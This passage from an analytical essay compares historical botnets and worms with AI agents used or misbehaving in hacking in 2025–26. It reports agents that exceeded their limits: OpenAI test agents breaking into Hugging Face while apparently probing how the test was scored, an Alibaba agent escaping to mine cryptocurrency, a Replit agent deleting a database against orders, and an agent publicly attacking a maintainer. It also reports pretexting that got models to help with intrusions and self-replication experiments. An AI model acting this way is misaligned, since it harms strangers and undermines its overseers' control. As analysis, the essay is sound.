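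The largest attack came in November 2025 and reached 31.4 terabits a second, about 50 times the one on Krebs's site in 2016 and nearly six times the largest of 2024. Cloudflare, which measured it, has a commercial interest in large figures because it sells protection against such attacks, but prosecutors also describe attacks of nearly 30 terabits a second. Divided among two million devices, 31.4 terabits a second is about 16 megabits a second each, which many home connections can handle. The attack lasted 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026), so a family watching television might have noticed at most a frozen picture.

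### What the operators sold

Aisuru's operators sold attacks to anyone who would pay, according to Mint's *US takes down ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ botnets that hijacked over 3 million IoT devices*. Prosecutors allege that Kimwolf's operators did the same, and that some victims lost more than $1 million. Kimwolf's bots also relayed other people's traffic for purposes including advertising fraud, attempts to take over accounts and the mass copying of websites. OODA Loop's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* reports that the operators also made money by forcing devices to install apps.

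One proxy company that Synthient linked to Kimwolf advertised more than six million household addresses at 30 cents per gigabyte of traffic (TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics*). At that price, a TV box that relayed one gigabyte a day would bring in 30 cents a day, before the proxy company took its share. By comparison, Ancheta earned a one-time sum of about 27 cents per machine from adware. Nobody outside the business knows how much traffic the average Kimwolf box carried, and with millions of addresses available, many may have been idle.

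### Arrests and takedowns

On 2 January 2026 Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf was exploiting, and the botnet's growth slowed somewhat. Other operators then copied the method, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), so they could exploit the same weakness without Kimwolf's code.

On 19 March authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized servers and web domains behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide* (2026) reports that the four had together infected more than three million devices. Prosecutors counted more than 200,000 attack commands from Aisuru, 90,000 from JackSkid, 25,000 from Kimwolf and 1,000 from Mossad. These totals are not comparable with the 15,194 attacks in the Mirai study,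 because its researchers merged repeated commands.

In May Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, whom Krebs had named in February as the person behind the alias "Dort". He faces charges in Canada and one US count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years (Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* (2026)). Butler had told Krebs that he had not used the alias since 2021 and that someone was impersonating him. No court has tested the evidence. Krebs's sources said that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany.

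Kimwolf survived the seizures. Unit 42 had found a new version on 3 February, six weeks earlier. Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*, reported in August that Kimwolf's bots find their command servers through a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger copied across thousands of computers. Police can ask a company to hand over a web domain, as they did with GameOver Zeus, but no company can delete an Ethereum entry.

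### Amateurs or professionals

Mirai and Kimwolf only partly fit the usual account, in which professionals replaced amateurs after 2003. Mirai's makers were after money, and so were Kimwolf's operators if the prosecutors are right. But they were about as young as the students who had written worms for attention, and some of their behaviour earned them nothing. Prosecutors allege that Butler ordered a "swatting" attack on Synthient's founder, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026), the complaint also shows that he did little to separate his online and real identities. Krebs was a target of threats and attacks, so he is not a neutral reporter, though the complaint also cites account, payment and message records.

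Money had become an ordinary motive for young men who might once have written worms to impress their friends. Ancheta was 21 when he went to prison, and the Russians who extorted bookmakers were about 20. Arrests may exaggerate how young operators are, since those who are never caught could be older and more discreet.

Profit-driven botnets can also be loud. Storm's operators kept theirs quiet because a PC that misbehaved was more likely to be cleaned, but hardly anyone checks a TV box for malware. An operator can use the box in a record attack for half a minute and then go back to renting out its connection, with little risk of losing it. The customers of an attack service are also paying for the disruption. A louder attack therefore increases *r*/*h*, because it raises the daily income *r* and barely changes *h*, the chance of losing the device.

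Police attention is a separate risk, and it affects the whole network at once. The four botnets attacked US Department of Defense addresses, which Mirai's original program was written not to scan, and the department's own investigators carried out the seizures in March.

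## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: who let them act, and what they did

The people behind Mirai and Kimwolf had to write, copy or buy code for each step their bots carried out. An AI agent can work out many of those steps itself. Since 2025, criminals, government hackers, AI companies and private users have let agents act with little supervision, and some of those agents have broken into strangers' computers.

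### A botnet run by conversation

In the best-documented criminal case, a Russian speaker known as "bandcampro" used Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers, to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic in March and April 2026. The security company TrendAI analyzed 200 logs of his sessions in *Six Minutes to Compromise*. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online or what was on the doctor's PC. The agent wrote the command server's code, installed it and sent the orders to the bots.

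On 23 March, after security software had started blocking his old set-up, he told the agent to study a short guide and move the botnet to a new server. The server was running six minutes later, but no bots had connected to it when he came back from a break. The agent traced the fault to a conflict between the old and new servers, but he had to shut down the old one himself. The bots were not all back until two hours and 40 minutes after his first instruction.

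TrendAI says he did 11% of the work, but that figure is his share of the text in the logs. A one-line order can matter more than pages of code, and he still chose what to steal and from whom.

TrendAI also argues that such an operation used to require hiring someone with years of experience, whereas the instructions now fit in three small text files that criminals can share. It says an experienced developer could have written the code within a day. People who couldn't program were already using ready-made bot kits in the mid-2000s. The agent acted more like an on-call technician, repairing the network when it broke. That makes seizing a server less useful, because the operator can rebuild it in an afternoon.

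The harm was modest. According to TrendAI, his wider campaign cracked 29 WordPress administrator accounts, got into one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. An attempt to use another victim's logins failed because the session grew too long for the model to keep track of. TrendAI found him because he had left his own files exposed online.

He asked Gemini for a worm, a self-spreading "agent-bomb" that would infect as many machines as possible. Gemini had accepted his claim to be an authorised security tester for most purposes, but it refused this request, and he went on to other things. Here the developer's safeguards limited what a careless user could release, but they may not do so reliably. Cisco Talos, a security research group that analysed files left behind by attackers, found that most of these attackers got AI models to comply without sophisticated tricks.

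Talos also found that experts got far more out of the same kind of tool than novices, who could produce malicious software, but of limited ability and with limited success. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, drew on a year of misuse cases at Anthropic and questioned whether technical sophistication is still a good guide to the risk an attacker poses. The two findings are compatible because an agent can supply techniques that a novice has never heard of, so the techniques used in an attack reveal less about the attacker, even though an expert will still use the agent better.

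Other criminals have attacked larger targets. TrendAI identified two groups, one working in Spanish and one in Portuguese, that used agents to break into government bodies and financial organisations in Latin America. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. TrendAI and Google both sell security services, and readers cannot tell how much was stolen from the phrase "industrial-scale" or the number of groups.

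### Espionage

The best-known case of a state using AI agents for hacking comes from a single source, Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. The hackers told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security firm and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

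Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. The hackers chose the targets and decided when to move from looking around to breaking in. The model also made mistakes that slowed them down, such as presenting logins that did not work as valid and public information as secret.

Outside experts were sceptical. Ferra.ru's *Эксперты усомнились в заявлениях Anthropic об автоматизации кибератак их ИИ*, a Russian report on their reactions, quotes researcher Daniel Card, who dismissed the announcement as marketing and called AI a powerful accelerator that cannot think for itself. Others said that an operator still had to correct the process, which is consistent with Anthropic's account. The 80–90% figure is harder to defend because Anthropic did not publish the evidence others would need to check it.

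### Worms in software packages

Programmers build software from packages, pieces of code that other people publish in public libraries. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, the main library for JavaScript. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm looked for the programmer's publishing login and used it to release infected versions of that programmer's own packages. The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave followed in November, with code that could delete a user's files if it found nothing to steal.

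Nobody has publicly established who wrote the worm. Unit 42 judged, with moderate confidence, that its author had used an AI model to write part of the code, because the code contained the kind of comments and emoji that such models often add. Even if that is right, AI helped only with the writing. Once released, the worm followed fixed instructions, as Sasser had.

An attack the month before had used AI more directly. Someone published infected versions of Nx, a popular programming tool. The malware, which was not a worm, looked for AI agents already installed on the victim's computer and prompted them to search it for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, using the file access the victim had already given them.

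### Agents that escaped from tests

In the largest known incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. No criminals were involved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

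The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models got into real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

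In a smaller case from December 2025, Chinese scientists linked with the technology company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

These developers resemble the student who released the 1988 worm more than Ancheta. They meant no harm to the organisations their agents reached and misjudged what the software could access. Unlike the student, they had security staff and had tried to contain the agents. They had also given the agents hacking tasks, so a containment mistake was more dangerous than it would have been in, for example, an arithmetic test.

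These are also the cases most likely to become public, because laboratories keep detailed logs and face pressure to disclose what they find. A criminal whose agent attacks the wrong victim has good reason to keep quiet.

### Agents run by private individuals

Agents that private individuals left running unattended have caused little documented harm to strangers. In the best-known cases, they harmed the person who had delegated the work. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application, although he had told it not to change anything. He later recovered the data.

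In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent then published an article attacking him by name. The public insult was unpleasant but far less serious than a hospital losing its computers.

The small number of reported cases doesn't show that such agents are safe. Few owners would notice if their agent quietly damaged someone else's system, and private owners have no general duty to report it. But if careless private users were already causing harm on the scale of Sasser, which stopped trains and other ordinary business within days, the victims would have noticed.

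### Worms in the laboratory

None of these agents copied itself from victim to victim, but researchers have been testing whether one could. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, evaluated seven leading models on the separate skills that replication requires, and no model had all of them. Models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running.

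Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, went further in the spring of 2026. It told models to find a weakness in another computer, break in, and install a working AI model there, which could then attack the next machine. According to The Slop News, an online news site, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' files, so the GPT and Claude models had to install Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead of copying themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Live Science reported that a year earlier the rates were 6% for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's. The smaller Qwen model, which did copy itself, succeeded in 33% of attempts.

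A worm keeps growing only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and a copy can try *k* machines before someone removes it, it makes *ks* copies on average. At a 6% success rate, a copy must try at least 17 vulnerable machines. At 33% it must try four, and at 81% two.

All these rates come from computers on which Palisade had planted weaknesses. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new victim would be conspicuous. Sasser, by comparison, was a few kilobytes of code. O'Reilly still thought this was probably the first time a model had shown that it could exploit weaknesses to copy itself to a new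 server.

In June 2026 a team led by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto built a prototype worm from freely available AI models. The worm examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it. The team released it into an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices, each with at least one real-world weakness. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports the averages from 15 runs, in which the worm operated for seven days without human help:

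| Measure | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which it gained high-level access | 23.1 of 33 |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 of 33 |

The longest chain reached seven generations. The Executive Brief gives the share of the network that the worm broke into as 73.8%, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% appears to come from dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses.

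The network had no firewall, antivirus or other monitoring software, and the team deliberately left out any means of concealment, so the result is a poor forecast for a well-run company. The conditions are more realistic for the places where worms have usually thrived, such as the NHS trusts that WannaCry infected.

Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by patching a few flaws. Papernot told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard in Hong Kong, that defenders facing an AI worm would have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, including reused passwords and badly configured databases. The worm would also give attackers a reason to target a rarely used laptop or a coffee shop's computer, which no human hacker would spend time on. Papernot stressed that a person still has to launch such a worm.

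### Anthropic's projection

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) is about a worm that would need no powerful computers. Zhou and Freeman work on the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. They published on 12 October, a month after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" within a year or less.

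A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The TV boxes in the study had only one to four gigabytes of memory to hold them, so Zhou and Freeman split a model across several boxes. They also tested other parts of the process separately. The results in this table come from their own summary, from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) and from Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*.

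| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Run a model of 26 billion parameters on 15 linked TV boxes costing about $55 each | Worked, at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Have a model of nine billion parameters set itself up on nine types of hardware | Worked on eight |
| Let that model leave notes for its successors | Set-up success rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% |
| Spread through eight simulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five runs |

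A token is a short word or part of one. At 0.39 tokens a second, a reply of 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text) would take about 43 minutes.

Nobody combined the parts on real household devices. In the eight-device test, Android Debug Bridge, the tool through which Kimwolf infected devices, was open without a password. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on what would happen outside the laboratory, which is fair, though many real TV boxes have the same weakness. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* describes the test as one model directing the spread of another, which would make it closer to Claude installing Qwen than to a program copying itself.

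Models that can complete the whole process are still too large for cheap devices, and the models that fit make mistakes when they have to combine the steps. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". Some newspapers merged the two projections. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, for example, reported that small models could be capable of autonomous replication by the end of the year. Matching GLM-5.2 would mean passing a simplified test in which the way in was left open, which is some way short of a working worm.

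In November, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical. The year was not yet over, and nothing had confirmed or refuted the projection.

### How fast such a worm could spread

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, mainly because setting up the model on weak hardware is slow. Centrum.cz reports that setup took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies. Growing from one copy to that number takes 17 doublings, which would take 51 days if each took three days, for example. At Mirai's early rate of one doubling every 76 minutes, it would take less than a day.

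All 133,000 copies together would have no more computing power than about 40 Nvidia H100s, the standard chips in AI data centres. That seems too little to hijack the entire internet, unless the worm also got into data centres. Zhou and Freeman consider that possibility but did not demonstrate it.

Slow growth also gives defenders a chance. Internet providers can quarantine infected customers by cutting them off from most of the web until they fix the problem. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures from the Mirai period, when quarantine cleaned 92% of infections in 14 days, against 74% among customers whom nobody had notified. If cleaning removes a constant share each day, 92% in 14 days is a daily rate of

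*h* = −ln(0.08) / 14 ≈ 0.18

A worm that would double every *T* days if left alone grows at a rate of ln 2 / *T*. It shrinks if this rate is less than *h*, which happens when *T* is longer than about 3.8 days. Even with the 74% figure, a worm that took more than about 7.2 days to double would die out.

The calculation is optimistic about cleaning. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which probably explains much of the 74%, and a worm that survived a restart would be harder to remove. Quarantine would also have to cover most infected homes, and many providers don't offer it. Still, "a doubling time of days" includes growth rates at which cleaning determines whether the worm spreads at all.

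TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* adds that such a worm would be fairly easy to spot, because each new device would have to receive several gigabytes of model files. Sending them more slowly would hide the traffic better but delay the spread further. However, Zhou and Freeman emphasise that the police would have no central server to seize. Unlike Storm, whose operators needed a few servers to run their network, a worm that carried its own model could do without them.

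### Martin, Bailey and other critics

In the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an "interesting technical paper" that showed signs of "vendor exaggeration", and said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis. He is right about what the TV-box test shows, but his comment deals less well with the test on simulated devices and the trend in Palisade's results. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University, thought the post made more sense as a hypothetical than as a prediction, and that nobody yet knew how likely the scenario was.

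Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote the 2017 study of Mirai, expects to see self-replicating models but doubts that they will take the form Anthropic describes. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points out that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although a person had to adapt the program for each new kind of chip. He says AI could do that work, which would change the economics of attacks without making new attacks possible. He does not think Anthropic demonstrated even this "in a compelling way".

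He also objects to the word "self-replicating", because a model split across 15 machines puts only a fragment on each, and no fragment can do anything alone. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. That program would be an ordinary bot like those in earlier cases, except that an AI would operate it. This design would also weaken the claim that there would be nothing to shut down, since defenders could target whatever was issuing the instructions.

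The objection about the word matters less for the victims. A group of 15 boxes that sets up another group of 15 is reproducing, even if no single box does, and the earlier growth calculation applies equally well to groups.

Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, accepted the projection more readily, though he would not have really worried until around the summer of 2027. Engadget also raised the possibility that Anthropic was promoting itself, since it filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies were worried about one another's recklessness.

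Safeguards affect who could release such a worm. Google could make Gemini refuse bandcampro's request because the model runs on Google's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and Canal said that practically any method a person could find through a web search would work. Nobody has a robust way to prevent this. If the models that run on a criminal's own equipment become good enough, he may soon be able to use one for requests that Gemini refuses.

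Bailey recommends the familiar remedies of patching devices, isolating them from one another and using good passwords. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new connected devices, but the ban doesn't help with TV boxes that people have already plugged in.

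## What the cases share, and whether the least cautious sets the risk

The table compares twelve worms, botnets and AI agents. It rates each maker's care only roughly, because most makers never explained themselves and their behaviour is the only evidence.

| Case | Maker | Motive | What the software did alone | Care to avoid capture | Care for infected machines | Care for third parties | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
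| Sobig, 2003 | Unknown | Probably money | Spread once people opened it | High | Some | None | Tens of millions of dollars, on rough estimates |
| Sasser, 2004 | Student of 18 | Not money | Spread and did the damage | Little | Little | None | Millions of computers at a standstill |
| Ancheta's bots, 2004–05 | Californian of about 20 | Money | Spread, while people gave the orders | Some | High | None | Damage to military networks, plus customers' attacks |
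| Storm, 2007–08 | Spammers | Money | Ran its own network, while people wrote the spam | High | High | None | Billions of spam messages |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | Unknown | Probably money | Spread, then waited for orders | High | High | Little | Millions of computers to clean |
| GameOver Zeus, 2011–14 | Organised group | Money | Little, since people robbed the accounts | High | High, until CryptoLocker | None outside Russia | Over $100 million |
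| Mirai, 2016 | Three Americans of about 20 | Money | Spread, while people chose targets | Some | Some | Little | Websites offline for days |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korean group (alleged) | Money | Everything after release | Some | Little | None | Over 200,000 computers, and £92 million for the NHS alone |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military officers (alleged) | Sabotage | Everything after release | Some | None | None | Probably several billion dollars |
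| Kimwolf, 2025–26 | Young men (alleged) | Money | Infected devices, while customers chose targets | Little | Some | None | Over $1 million for some victims |
| Botnet run through Gemini, 2026 | One Russian speaker | Money | Wrote code and ran servers on request | Little | Unclear | None | 29 cracked accounts and one emptied wallet |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | AI company | Testing | Planned and carried out a break-in | Not relevant | Not relevant | Some, but isolation failed | Break-in at Hugging Face |

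Almost nobody in the table took much care to spare strangers, yet the harm ranged from one emptied cryptocurrency wallet to costs of several billion dollars. Indifference alone can't explain that range. The makers' capabilities explain much more of it.

### The least careful were rarely the most capable

The least-cautious-delegator model assumes that many people have access to a dangerous technology. The cases support that assumption, since kits and published source code let people who could never have written a bot run a botnet. But few of those people could do much with the code. Symantec counted nearly twice as many new Windows viruses and worms in 2005 as in 2004, but less than a fifth as many serious ones.

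In 2023 an anonymous developer recklessly instructed an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. The agent searched the web, posted on Twitter and did no known damage. The Russian speaker who ran a botnet through Gemini also asked for a program that would infect as many machines as possible, and the harm he is known to have done was modest. The officers accused of releasing NotPetya did vastly more damage and planned far more carefully, spending six months preparing, hiding their identities and collecting information about the companies they could reach.

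One reason to expect this pattern is that a powerful worm usually takes time, money and several kinds of expertise, and people who can organise all that can usually plan ahead in other ways too. But skill matters only when defences are good enough to stop the unskilled. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Sasser's author was 18. The model describes those years fairly well, because an impulsive teenager could do about as much damage as anyone else.

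### Profit and caution

Profit gave botnet operators a reason to keep infected machines working and to stay out of prison, but not to protect the people who received the spam or lost their savings. When criminals did spare someone, they usually benefited from it themselves. For example, GameOver Zeus's operators left Russian banks alone, and Mirai's makers avoided IP addresses belonging to the US Department of Defense.

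Even the criminals' care for infected machines lasted only while it was profitable. The GameOver Zeus group kept infected PCs running for two years, then locked the files on some of them when ransom paid better. These criminals' caution depended on prices, so the same people could become more or less cautious. The model treats caution as a fixed trait when it ranks people from most to least cautious.

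### Who made the most damaging worms

The model also assumes that one release is enough to do harm. That was true of Sasser, WannaCry and NotPetya, but not of GameOver Zeus. Its fraudsters had to rob each account themselves, so the harm depended on how many people were working and for how long.

Professionals created NotPetya, the costliest worm. If the American indictment is accurate, the officers behind it accepted wide damage in order to hit Ukraine. Their failing was different from that of a student who misjudges his own program, and a warning to be careful would have made little difference to them.

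WannaCry comes close to a controlled experiment on how much a tool matters. Its makers had managed only a few small attacks before they added the leaked EternalBlue exploit, and then they locked computers in at least 100 countries. Some researchers think they released the final version by mistake, but there is no sign that they had become less careful, so most of the increase in harm must have come from the exploit.

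The publication of Mirai's code had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Whoever ran the botnet that disrupted Sony and Dyn in October 2016 had probably downloaded the program rather than written it. Sony estimated that the attack cost it about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget.

The least-cautious-delegator model works best after a leak or a release of this kind. Once anyone could download EternalBlue, the NSA's own caution no longer mattered, and the harm depended on the least restrained people who could get it to work.

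### Adding damage to the formula

The original formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, leaves out how much damage a release does. The expected damage from a group is

number of people or teams × chance that each releases something × damage per release

The cases fit the original claim less well than the narrower claim that risk depends mainly on the least cautious of those able to do great harm. Under the two claims, the main risk can come from different people, as an invented example shows. The example uses chances for one year and arbitrary units of damage.

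| Group | Number | Chance that each releases | Damage per release | Expected damage | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 10,000 | 1% | 1 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| Criminal groups | 20 | 50% | 200 | 2,000 | Almost 100% |
| State units | 3 | 10% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 27% |

Amateurs are behind about nine in ten releases but only 2% of the expected damage. The original formula ranks state units last, although they account for 59% of the damage. Persuading one state unit to stop for good would prevent 1,000 units of expected damage a year, the same as persuading 100,000 amateurs, ten times as many as there are.

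If a new tool let each amateur do 50 units of damage per release, the amateurs' total would rise to 5,000 and they would become the most dangerous group, even though none of them had become less careful. They would overtake the criminal groups at 20 units per release and the state units at 30.

Deterring amateurs one at a time would still achieve very little, because each accounts for only half a unit a year. Reducing the damage every release can do would help much more. If patches and firewalls cut the damage per amateur release from 50 units to five, the amateurs' total would fall to 500.

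### Objections to the revised claim

The sample is small, at twelve cases, and most are well known because they did harm or seemed about to, so thousands of failed worms are missing. Kapoor and Narayanan criticize records of AI failures for a similar reason: they rely on news reports and so reflect what journalists choose to cover.

A short record can also miss the worst events. In the invented example, the chance that no state unit releases anything in five years is 0.729^5, or about 21%. Someone who studied only those years would conclude that state units were harmless.

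Errors in the damage figures could change the ranking too. If a state release did 6,000 units of damage instead of 10,000, states would rank below the criminal groups. Real estimates vary by more than that. The largest estimate of Merck's loss from NotPetya is nearly five times the smallest. No plausible error would make the botnet run through Gemini as harmful as NotPetya, but the order of criminals and states is much less certain.

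Quiet theft makes that order even more doubtful. NotPetya was probably the costliest single worm, but criminals may well have done more damage in total. Chainalysis's estimates of ransomware payments for 2023 and 2024 add up to about $2 billion, excluding victims' lost business, and Sandee thought the official total for GameOver Zeus was too low. A worm that shuts down a shipping company makes the news, but thefts from a thousand small firms may never be counted together. The revised claim can cover both kinds of harm, since a group can do great damage in one day or over several years, but it doesn't show that states matter more than criminals.

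Defences also changed. The Windows firewall made it much harder for worms like Sasser to spread, so the fall in amateur damage after 2004 is weak evidence of whether amateurs became more careful. The Knight First Amendment Institute credits safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, better patching and "bug bounties" (payments to people who report flaws). The damage from a release therefore depends on the victims' defences as well as the attacker, and the number of people able to do great harm can grow or shrink even if nobody's skills change.

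### Command over software

Most of the criminals in these cases wanted software they could control. The makers of Sobig, GameOver Zeus and Conficker used cryptographic keys so that nobody else could send commands to their programs. A worm that selected its own targets and did not respond to its maker's commands would be of little use to a spammer or an extortionist.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes what an agent can do from how much its developer lets it do unsupervised. It describes five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while one that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unwatched in the background. The GameOver Zeus fraudsters kept the operator's role because their judgement was worth money, whereas Sasser's creator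 was at most an observer.

Some criminals now leave more of that judgement to software. ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have 'weaponized' its tools* describes a hacker who used Claude Code against 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and threatened to publish their data unless they paid. The hacker let the model choose which files to copy and set ransoms based on the victims' financial records. Criminals can delegate this much and still stay in control, since the money has to reach them.

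A criminal who wants money therefore has good reason to use AI agents heavily but little reason to release one that nobody can control. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the biggest current threat was people using AI to improve their hacking (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026)). An expert quoted by Live Science also considered this a more pressing threat than AI systems roaming the internet by themselves. But the profit motive doesn't restrain people who want attention or destruction, and it doesn't prevent accidents.

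### Open-weight and hosted models

Open-weight models resemble Mirai's published code in that their developers cannot recall them. Users can also remove the models' precautions, much as one group of Mirai operators deleted the Defense Department from the list of addresses to skip.

However, Mirai ran on a security camera, and the most capable open-weight models need far more powerful machines. GLM-5.2, which spread through eight simulated devices in Anthropic's test, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

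The need for powerful machines may not keep amateurs out for long. The Toronto prototype worm used a model that fits on a single graphics processor, and CleverHans Lab, the group behind it, shows how weaker infected machines sent their queries to infected machines that had such a processor. An attacker might therefore need to own very little hardware. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access does little more than gain time to repair defences.

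A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can cut off a particular user. Anthropic did this when it banned the accounts behind the attacks on the 17 organisations. Nobody could have done that to Ancheta, because he had his bot's code on his own computer. But a developer has to notice the abuse before it can ban anyone, and criminals are good at stealing logins. TechRadar reports that Anthropic also warned of a worm that would use stolen credentials to run on commercial AI services. The companies that run those services could still cut it off.

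Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a developer can stop misuse within the model, because a model often can't tell what a request is for. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a thief, and each step of an attack can look innocent on its own. They accept that safeguards hinder casual attackers. This matters in the three-group example, because a new tool would most increase the damage that casual attackers do.

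### Accidents at careful companies

Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face. People disagree about whether this was a lapse in care. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that such testing was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' ability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex, closely connected systems.

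Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, disagrees. In the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in and that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility.

Saxe and Khlaaf could both be right, since a whole industry can have poor habits. If Khlaaf is right, a stricter company could run the same tests safely. If this was a normal accident, even a strict company would eventually have one, and the only sure way to reduce the risk would be to run fewer tests or test weaker models. Either way, OpenAI was far from the least cautious user of AI in 2026, and its mistake mattered because its agents were so capable.

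The disclosed damage was limited, according to Scientific American. The agents also did little to hide. ThePrint's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are really terrible burglars* (2026) reports that they generated more than 17,000 actions and queries, and that Hugging Face noticed the surge. A criminal who wanted to keep operating would probably have told them to be less conspicuous.

### Whether incentives restrain delegators

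Kapoor and Narayanan's case that firms will avoid poorly controlled AI has some recent support. In a paper they co-wrote, described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), they propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that usually succeeds but fails unpredictably is hard to trust with a job where one failure is expensive, so a firm that measured reliability would have a reason to hold back from using it there.

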